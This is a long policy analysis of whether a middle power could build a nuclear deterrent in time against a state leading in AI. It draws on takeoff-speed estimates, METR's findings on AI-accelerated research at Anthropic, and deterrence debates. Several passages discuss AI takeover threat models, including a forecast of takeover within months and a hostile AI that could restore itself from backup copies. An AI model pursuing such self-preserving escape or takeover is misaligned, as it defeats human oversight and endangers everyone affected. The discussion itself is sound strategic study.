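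In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think a takeoff of hours or days is very unlikely, though Bostrom thought it possible. Their main reason is that training a leading system takes about three months. They also note that an earlier model gave a takeoff of months even with aggressive inputs. But Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten training and experiments as the takeoff proceeds, and developers can make some improvements without training a new system. These two points make a takeoff of less than a year plausible, but not one that lasts only days.

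Algorithms have improved at very different rates. Forethought cites an analysis covering several decades of progress in many families of algorithms, most of them outside AI. On very large problems, nearly half of the families had hardly become more efficient, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year. Language models have so far been among the faster-improving algorithms, with training efficiency doubling about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A new kind of AI might not improve as quickly.

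Slow adoption is a different sort of limit. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in early 2026 that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian. AI itself could still improve quickly, because an AI company could automate its own laboratory while most ministries and factories carried on as before. But slow adoption by the AI leader could lengthen the window.

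Christiano, the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, argued for it in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". By November 2026, thezvi reports, he was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months. This is partly compatible with his earlier view, because even a takeoff that is slow by his test would be very fast by ordinary standards.

### The longer loops through chips and factories

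If software alone can't sustain a takeoff, AI could still speed up its own progress by improving the supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by how much of the supply chain AI has to automate. The percentages below are their rough estimates of the chance that progress accelerates after automation, leaving aside regulation and war.

| Type | Work that AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance of acceleration |
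|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new system | About 50% |
| AI technology | AI research and chip research | Many months to make enough new chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 90% |

The slower types are more likely to accelerate because their returns are better. Each doubling of research on computer hardware has led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories if there are enough raw materials. If the robots also improve their own designs, output more than doubles.

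The longer loops also allow more total improvement. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Better chips could add six more, and building more factories could add another five using the energy available on Earth. An industrial takeoff might therefore start slowly but eventually become faster than software alone could make it.

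They describe three scenarios. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip research is enough to speed up AI progress, which stays near its 2020–2024 pace until automated factories begin to raise it. In the bumpy scenario, a burst of software progress slows after about a thousandfold improvement, and progress accelerates again later through chips and factories. In the rapid scenario, the burst of software progress continues over months to at least a millionfold improvement, and the resulting AI then finds ways to build chips and factories much faster.

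Davidson and colleagues don't say how many years the gradual scenario would take. But its slowest steps are building factories and robots, and several rounds of construction at today's speeds would take a decade or more. The bumpy scenario would be harder for a threatened government to interpret. The government might panic during the first burst or relax during the pause, but it couldn't tell from either how much time was left.

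Power would also be less concentrated in a slower takeoff. The United States has most of the chips and leading developers, so a software explosion would probably happen there. An explosion that needed better chips would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are essential to the chip industry. Japan and South Korea would therefore have some influence over its pace, whether or not they chose to build nuclear weapons.

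### Published takeoff lengths

The estimates start and end at different points, so their durations are not directly comparable.

| Source | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | AI can do all AI research | More than three years of progress at recent rates | Under 4 months: about 40%; under 1 year: about 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI can do all AI research | More than ten years of progress at recent rates | Under 4 months: about 10%; under 1 year: about 20% |
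| AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecast | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year: 30%; under 3 years: 60% |
| AI 2027, as summarised by Astral Codex Ten | AI passes human level | Superintelligence | About 6 to 9 months |
| Davidson and colleagues, rapid scenario | Software explosion begins | At least a millionfold improvement in software | Months |
| Davidson and colleagues, range of possibilities | People drive AI progress | AI drives AI progress | Months to decades |

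These end points describe how well AI performs or who does the research, not whether a country has a decisive strategic advantage. In AI 2027, China steals the leading American system and stays nearly level with the United States, so superintelligence arrives without giving either country a decisive lead. But an advantage could also come before the end point. In the same scenario, the US government may see AI's potential for a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare by early 2027, months before AI passes the human level. A government that used any of these durations as its window could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much time it has.

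## Measured AI progress and the size of the leader's lead

Most takeoff models measure a takeoff's length from the point when AI can do all of a company's AI research. As far as outsiders know, no company had reached that point by November 2026. But METR reported that month that Anthropic, a leading developer, was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because AI was helping with the work. A government watching for a takeoff could reasonably take this speedup as the first sign of one.

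### Task horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours on a two-hour task.

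To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the AI attempt each one six times. It then fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold each year. METR later enlarged its set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new results, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. The figure depends on where the trend starts. Poleg, in *Old/New*, gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, a little over four months.

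The measure no longer works well for the strongest models. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In early September that was still the newest entry in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When a model completes nearly every task, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time is beyond the longest tasks tested, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move that estimate by many hours. METR's Joel Becker had already said in February that the group was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. Task horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up again in the second half of 2026.

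### The Epoch index

The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a later analysis, Epoch AI put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

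Since 2024 the index has followed a straight line. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, each year's gain should be larger than the last. The public record so far looks more like the result of a single improvement in method that raised the pace once. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.

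### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data and staff from mid-August to late October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which METR published on 5 November. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and include three internal models whose training ended between July and October. METR's overall range, which allows for other uncertainties, is 1.3 to 3 times, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.)

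METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR also found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year. But it concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

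The evidence for the speed-up is better than the evidence for its cause. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions. He defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

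The bend in Anthropic's line may have another explanation. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch index, and thezvi suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that part of its acceleration may have come from catching up as it gained resources and changed its focus. This would explain why Anthropic sped up while the public frontier kept to its straight line. The explanation fits less well with Anthropic's unreleased models, which were better than anything the public had seen. A similar investigation of OpenAI would help settle the question.

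Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August it said its models had not reached this point, and it held the same position in its November report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that the company can't say this with confidence after METR's findings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold.

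Part of the dispute may be about arithmetic. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), just short of doubling. METR's range easily includes values above 2, so Anthropic's position is possible but depends on a difference too small for the evidence to establish.

### Productivity and the pace of progress

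Estimates of AI's effect on research are smaller when they measure something closer to overall AI progress. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors added about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, AI has made each researcher more than twice as productive, though he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis. The measured pace of progress was 1.9 times the earlier pace. Writing code is only part of research, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

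Self-reports are a particularly weak guide to how much AI helps people work. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February METR (2026) judged that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much. One problem was that METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. AI users surveyed by METR in May reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. They put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027, but METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt the size of these numbers.

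The companies' own safety reports can be unreliable too. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on automated research in an Anthropic report from February and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

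In July 2026 OpenAI rated all its GPT-5.6 models below "High" for AI self-improvement on its own scale. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released at that level. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework describes High as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That is far from replacing the researchers, but OpenAI's models reached it within about four months of being rated below it.

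### How far informed observers disagree

METR's result surprised people who follow AI closely. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

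At the other extreme, thezvi wrote after the report that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A year of data from one company can't support a forecast that precise. Greenblatt's highest figure, 1.3 times, matches the bottom of METR's overall range, so even the modest forecasts may not have been badly wrong.

A software intelligence explosion had not begun by Davidson and Houlden's definition, because people still directed the research and did its most important parts. But if software accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as they assume for AI in general, then progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace with no faster growth in computing power means its software was improving about 2.8 times as fast as before. That is within their range of 2 to 32 times for a fully automated company, although Anthropic was far from fully automated.

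### How long one company stays ahead

Companies rarely stay ahead of their American rivals for long. In Epoch's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 held the top score for 104 days, until Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 16 days later. Epoch's 90 percent range for Gemini's score, 142.6 to 147.3, overlaps with the ranges for both OpenAI models, so Google may never have led.

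The race was just as close in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The two companies' models scored almost the same on the Epoch index. Each company chose which results to advertise in its announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" for Fable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost.

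Comparing released models leaves out any that companies are still keeping internal. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of a model whose training ended in August or September, so the public got it about six weeks to three months later. By then Anthropic had already trained a newer model. If a foreign government judged the AI leader by its released products, its information would be at least that far out of date.

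### The gap between the United States and China

The national lead probably matters more to a threatened state than any one company's lead, since an American government could draw on several companies at once. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and fourteen months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A middle power with enough chips could therefore have run a model less than a year behind the leader's public models without developing its own.

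A lag of seven months means more when progress is faster:

gap in capability = lag × pace of progress

The table applies this to the Epoch index, starting from its recent rate of 14 points a year.

| Case | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries advance at 14 points a year | 7 months | 8 points |
| Both advance at 28 points a year | 7 months | 16 points |
| Only the leader speeds up to 28, after one year | 19 months at the follower's pace | 22 points |

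Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out about six and a half months apart. In the second case China would still be seven months behind, but the capability gap would have doubled. In the third the gap would grow by another 14 points every year. If AI made ten years of progress in one year, as it does in about a fifth of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, a seven-month lag would equal nearly six years of progress at recent rates. The index doesn't measure how much military power any of these gaps would give the leader.

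Followers have kept up partly by copying. They can read published research and train their own models on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. A leader that kept its best models inside the company would make distillation much harder, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that it already considers its research methods worth hiding. The lag of the past few years may therefore be a poor guide to the lag during a takeoff, unless followers can steal what the leader withholds.

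### Pauses in 2026

The pace of a takeoff also depends on decisions by companies and governments. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused all work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The pause shows that a leading company will slow down for safety, at least briefly. By mid-November OpenAI had released Astra and then an improved version.

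A government can also impose a delay. The United States made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because users had found a way around its safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, expected it back within about two weeks. Withdrawing a product doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research, so it may do little to slow a takeoff and may make progress harder for other countries to see.

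A coordinated slowdown could lengthen the window much more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, did not. METR investigated until late October and did not find that Anthropic had slowed down. Anthropic finished training its newest internal model in September or October.

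## Strategic arguments: what an AI leader could do to a state that is building a bomb or has just built one

The formula for the window assumes that the AI leader leaves the threatened state alone while that state decides to build a weapon, builds it and deploys it. A leader that wanted to keep its advantage would probably interfere, and advanced AI might help it do so. Until the first weapon is ready, the leader can attack the programme without risking nuclear retaliation by the builder, but after that it has to consider whether a weapon might survive the attack and reach one of its cities.

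### Finding the programme, or hiding it

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that AI already helps governments look for secret nuclear work. Commercial satellites take detailed pictures every day, and software helps analysts search them. Intelligence agencies use similar software to look for suspicious purchases in trade, banking and shipping records. International inspectors have been slower to adopt new methods. Most of their big improvements followed a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret plants in 1991. Promising software can go unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets.

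AI could also help a state that is building a bomb. Allison and Herzog expect AI to replace some of the specialists the state would otherwise have to train, and to help the state make equipment that export controls stop it from buying. Alexander Montgomery is more sceptical, because states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different because most countries already have people who use it for other purposes. They point to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military drone force, although a racing drone is much simpler than an enrichment plant.

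AI advice would save the most time at the design stage, which the Nth Country Experiment suggests was never the main obstacle. To shorten a programme by years, AI would have to speed up building and running the plants that produce fissile material. A state building a bomb would also have to choose between an open-weight model, probably some months behind the best, and a better model run by one of the AI leader's companies, which could refuse the state's requests or report them.

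### A model of the race between hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog built a formal model of this contest. It has two scores, P for technologies that help a state build a bomb unnoticed and D for technologies that help others detect it:

relative advantage = P − D

In 2025, when the model starts, P is 20 and D is 50, because most experts think the detectors are ahead. P then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, since even excellent AI would leave a builder short of materials and bound by physics. D rises in steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. The chance of detecting a programme depends on the gap:

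chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

In the model, detectors find about 98 percent of programmes when they lead by ten points and about 12 percent when they trail by ten. The model has a minimum detection chance of 10 percent because something may always give a programme away.

Allison and Herzog assume a 5 percent chance each year that some state starts a secret weapons programme. They simulate ten years at three speeds of AI progress. In some runs, the detectors get three larger upgrades, in the first, third and sixth years. In others, secret attempts become up to four times as frequent once hiding is much easier than detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

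| AI progress | Time for hiding technology to double | Standard assumptions | Early detection upgrades | More attempts when hiding is easy | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The results depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D, because the chance of detection drops sharply at that point. With transformative AI, P overtakes D after about thirteen months. The early upgrades delay this by only about four months, so they barely change the ten-year risk. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection could contain the danger if AI improves at a moderate pace. If AI improves very fast, they would put more effort into controlling the spread of AI models and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

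Nobody has observed a weapons programme that AI helped to hide, so there are no cases to test the model against. Allison and Herzog offer it as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast, and say they based the numbers for opportunistic attempts on "plausibility rather than precedent". They defend the 5 percent figure partly by counting the secret programmes discovered since 1991, but that count can't show how many stayed hidden. They also say raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their formula implies a fall of only about 6 percent.

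The model also leaves out build time. Each attempt can be detected only once, at the start, whereas a real programme has to stay hidden until it finishes. With the minimum 10 percent risk of detection every year, a programme would have a 59 percent chance of staying hidden for five years and a 35 percent chance of staying hidden for ten.

The model also assumes that commercial AI helps the builders while slow-moving institutions do the detecting, which fits a takeoff badly. During a takeoff, the AI leader's intelligence services could have the best AI before anyone else, and they wouldn't need an international committee's permission to use it. A takeoff concentrated in one country would therefore more likely favour the detector, although AI that spread evenly around the world might favour the hider, as Allison and Herzog fear.

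### Sabotage and pressure while the bomb is unfinished

Once it knows about a programme, the AI leader could try to break it, as attackers did in Iraq, Syria and Iran. AI might find weaknesses in a plant's software much faster than human hackers, and could attack many suppliers and laboratories at once. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay, suggests that a leader could use deniable, automated attacks to wear down a nuclear-armed rival's industry, economic growth and military research. Such attacks would be safer against a state that had no bomb yet.

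The builder can make such attacks harder by keeping its important computers off outside networks. This is only a partial defence, since Stuxnet reached machines in Iran that had no internet connection. It also slows the work, because engineers can't freely share data or use AI services that run elsewhere.

Economic pressure could work faster than sabotage and needs no advanced AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage lists ways to enforce safety rules on countries that develop AI, including withholding chips and cloud computing, switching off exported chips remotely, and trade embargoes. An AI leader could use the same measures against a country that was building a bomb. South Korea gave in to American pressure in the 1970s, and a country whose companies and ministries ran on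 American AI would have more to lose.

The leader might still hesitate. If the builder is an ally, an attack would alarm every other ally, and some might start their own programmes. The leader's government might also be too busy with its main rival to act early. But the builder would be unwise to rely on the leader's inattention for five years or more, especially if the leader has AI to help it watch.

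### Two answers to whether a nuclear deterrent survives AI

A state may finish its bomb despite all this. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what the bomb could then prevent in two cases. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that wins the AI race cannot rule the world, because a nuclear-armed state it invaded could still destroy its cities. But nuclear weapons protect little beyond home territory. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake there to risk a Russian strike on its own cities. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win many such conflicts, since both sides would fight them with conventional forces. They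 think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

This limit matters less to a middle power than to the United States, because a middle power has fewer distant interests to defend. Its ministers mainly want to avoid being invaded or having terms dictated to them at home. But a bomb would be little help if the AI leader demanded trade concessions or control of a port, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over either.

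In the other case, AGI lets its owner disable a rival's arsenal. The owner could then threaten a nuclear attack without fear of reprisal and demand tribute or territory. Goldstein and Salib think this would be dangerous whoever won the race, because states would take desperate measures to protect their deterrents before a rival could disable them. A government might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically if its leaders are killed. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. A new nuclear state would have to consider these steps while its officers were still learning to handle the weapons.

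### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the second case is likely enough to plan for. Goldstein and Salib summarise his 2024 essay as claiming that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an opponent's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them.

Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether an AI leader could disable another state's nuclear weapons. Warheads are simple devices by modern standards, and nobody can hack them directly because they are not connected to networks. Many American weapons are on submarines, and sea water limits how far engine noise carries, no matter how intelligent the listener is. They also warn against assuming that an AI will be all-powerful.

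The political scientist James Fearon is more confident that deterrence will survive. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and that nobody could rehearse it. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or find ways to deliver them without missiles. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally too hard for any machine.

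Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have needed a great-power ally to survive, but now it can deter an invasion alone. He compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state fighting for its survival may bid higher than a much stronger state whose survival is not at stake.

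North Korea is good evidence that a poor state can hold off a rich one, but it had other protection. Fearon notes that the South Korean capital is close enough to the border for a conventional bombardment to do terrible damage. North Korea also had decades to build its arsenal. Fearon adds the condition that the weapons must be placed well enough to survive a first strike, which a new nuclear state could hardly meet.

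The number of weapons makes a large difference, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an attacker has a chance p of destroying each weapon and the attempts succeed or fail independently:

chance that at least one of n weapons survives = 1 − pⁿ

If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of eliminating each warhead, and each attempt is independent, at least one of 600 warheads, roughly China's total, is almost certain to survive. With 100 warheads the chance that at least one survives is 63 percent, and with five it is 5 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since five bombs in one bunker would probably all be lost together. Still, a 5 percent chance of losing a city may be enough to deter a government that has little to gain from attacking.

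How much risk a leader would accept also depends on what it values. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, in an exchange with a reader, that a democratic American government would attack only if it were almost certain to escape a catastrophic response. An authoritarian government might accept more damage, and a hostile AI more still, since it could restore itself from backup copies. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a leader able to defeat any opponent may still lose more than it gains by doing so, because a war would use up resources and end profitable trade. Even a small arsenal would add to the leader's losses.

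### Why small arsenals buy the least time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Aschenbrenner's and Fearon's. It predicts that nuclear weapons will hold off an AI leader for a while, and argues that a state must use that time to develop its own AI and make its arsenal harder to destroy.

The essay describes three ways an AI leader could get past a deterrent. First, it could strike to destroy the weapons or cut off the people who order their use, though according to the essay, probably no government could be confident enough of success to try. Second, it could build defences to stop the missiles that survived a first strike, but these would be expensive and slow to build. Third, it could avoid a nuclear response by making demands too small to justify one, and use AI to persuade the other government to give way. This last method is hard to control, because nobody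 can predict which demand a frightened government will decide is too much.

The essay argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and would keep improving its forces. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might hold out for some time and then decline as the Soviet Union did. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to overcome because they have fewer warheads, have fewer ways to deliver them, and depend more on trade with the leading states.

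A state that had just built its first weapon would be weaker than any of the small powers the essay discusses. It might have a handful of bombs and no missile that could reach the AI leader. If it had also spent its best engineers and much of its budget on the bomb, it would be further behind in AI than when it started. The essay's argument would then be a reason not to build the bomb, because time helps only a state that can use it.

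But the essay assumes that the AI leader keeps pulling ahead and wants to dominate everyone else. If the takeoff slows, or the leader's voters lose interest in foreign quarrels, a delay of a few years could be enough for the state.

### How long an AI lead takes to become military power

An AI company could have a superintelligent system long before its country's armed forces had any new weapons. Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design still has to go through engineering, manufacturing and training, each of which involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He therefore expects the largest military gains to go to whichever state learns to run its defence industry much better, which he regards as more a political problem than a technical one.

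The American missile defence project Golden Dome is a useful test of official promises about speed. President Trump approved a design on 20 May 2025 and said it would cost $175 billion and be "done in about three years" (DefenseScoop, 2025). His executive order had called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including by Russia and China.

The plan has since shrunk, and anything like the system in the original order would now take about ten years instead of three. On 17 September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, said that it would have two stages. The first, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to stop a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise attack on America's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would depend on technology that is not ready yet, as the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*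 (2026) reports.

Pflughoeft reports in Aerospace America that Guetlein insisted in May that the summer 2028 delivery would be a working capability, not a demonstration. That may be true of a modest system. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the delivery could consist of the existing interceptors in Alaska and a few additions, such as shorter-range defences around Washington.

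The interceptors in space are the hardest part. A satellite can hit a missile during launch only if it happens to be overhead, so the defender needs many satellites to keep a few in the right place. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system that broadly fits the order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, with the space interceptors making up about 70 percent of the purchase cost. Even that system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Guetlein's estimate is $185 billion over ten years. He says outsiders have misunderstood the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it.

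Money and testing could delay the project further. The administration asked for about $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate majority leader suggested in September that the bill containing the request was unlikely to pass. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reports that members of both parties are frustrated by slow progress. Guetlein said in August that twelve contractors had passed the first of four test stages for space interceptors. Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"* cites a later Bloomberg report that the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and several other companies from parts of the contest after they failed that stage. Flight tests are due to start in 2027.

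Golden Dome shows how long such a project takes when people design it and Congress funds it year by year. Superintelligent AI might find a cheaper design within weeks, and automated factories might build it much faster. But somebody would have to build those factories first, and building Aschenbrenner's billions of drones would require them too. An AI leader that had won the software race would probably still need at least a year, and perhaps several, before it could physically disarm a large nuclear power.

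This delay gives much less protection to a state with a new and tiny arsenal. The part of Golden Dome meant for small attacks is due in 2028, and the interceptors in Alaska are already in place. Attacks on computer networks and attempts to manipulate officials need no new factories. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that three years of construction would give a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the shield. That is true of a state that already has a production line for warheads, but no state has built its first bomb in less than three years.

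### Threatening data centres instead of building a bomb

A state that can't build a bomb in time might try to slow the AI leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence alone, and expect threats of cyberattacks, or even missile strikes, on the rival's data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction and recommend making it stable, because they think it is the safest available path.

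Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, breaks their argument into three claims, with China as the threatened state and the United States as the leader. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone. It must then act, and delay American AI by at least six months. The United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts these at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it:

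0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The first claim depends on the length of the takeoff. Delaney thinks a takeoff of months to years would give China time to notice and respond. A faster one might take it by surprise, and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Hackers or saboteurs could act within months to years, because they need no fissile material and the most advanced chips are in a small number of large data centres. A nuclear programme would have enough time only if the takeoff lasted as long as the very top of that range.

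Delaney also collects the objections. China might fear retaliation too much to attack, or prefer to catch up by copying. AI improves gradually and the leader could keep each step small, so no single event would mark the moment to strike. The leader could also move its computers underground or spread training over many sites, though this would take time and money. But Delaney notes that an attacker could start with minor sabotage and escalate, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate.

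An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, expresses doubt that deterrence can work here. If the first country to build AGI wins everything, both sides have a reason to rush out an unsafe system before the other does, and a threat to attack may only make them hurry. This argument is persuasive if the winner really would take everything, but if the leader's gains would be smaller or slower to arrive, as Fearon expects, each side loses less by waiting and a negotiated slowdown becomes easier.

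What governments believe about the AI leader's advantage may matter more than its true size. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. He adds that sabotage and cyberattacks are hard to deter by threatening retaliation because they are hard to trace. A weak state might find them attractive, since it could slow the leader down without admitting it. But a state that wants to deter the leader has to say what it will do, and so gives up its anonymity.

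A middle power without nuclear weapons also couldn't make China's threat work unless a nuclear power supported it, because in Delaney's version the United States backs down for fear of nuclear war. If such a state sabotaged an American data centre and the United States found out, it would have little protection against the response. A successful attack might gain it six months, which would help a state that had nearly finished a bomb but not one that had just started. The most damaging attack on Delaney's list, a nuclear explosion high above the United States to destroy electronics, could set AI back by years, but only a state that already had nuclear weapons could carry it out.

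## The two times set side by side

A middle power that wants its own deterrent against an AI leader will have it in time only if

D + B + F < W

As before, D is the delay before the decision, B the build time, F the further time to a deterrent and W the window.

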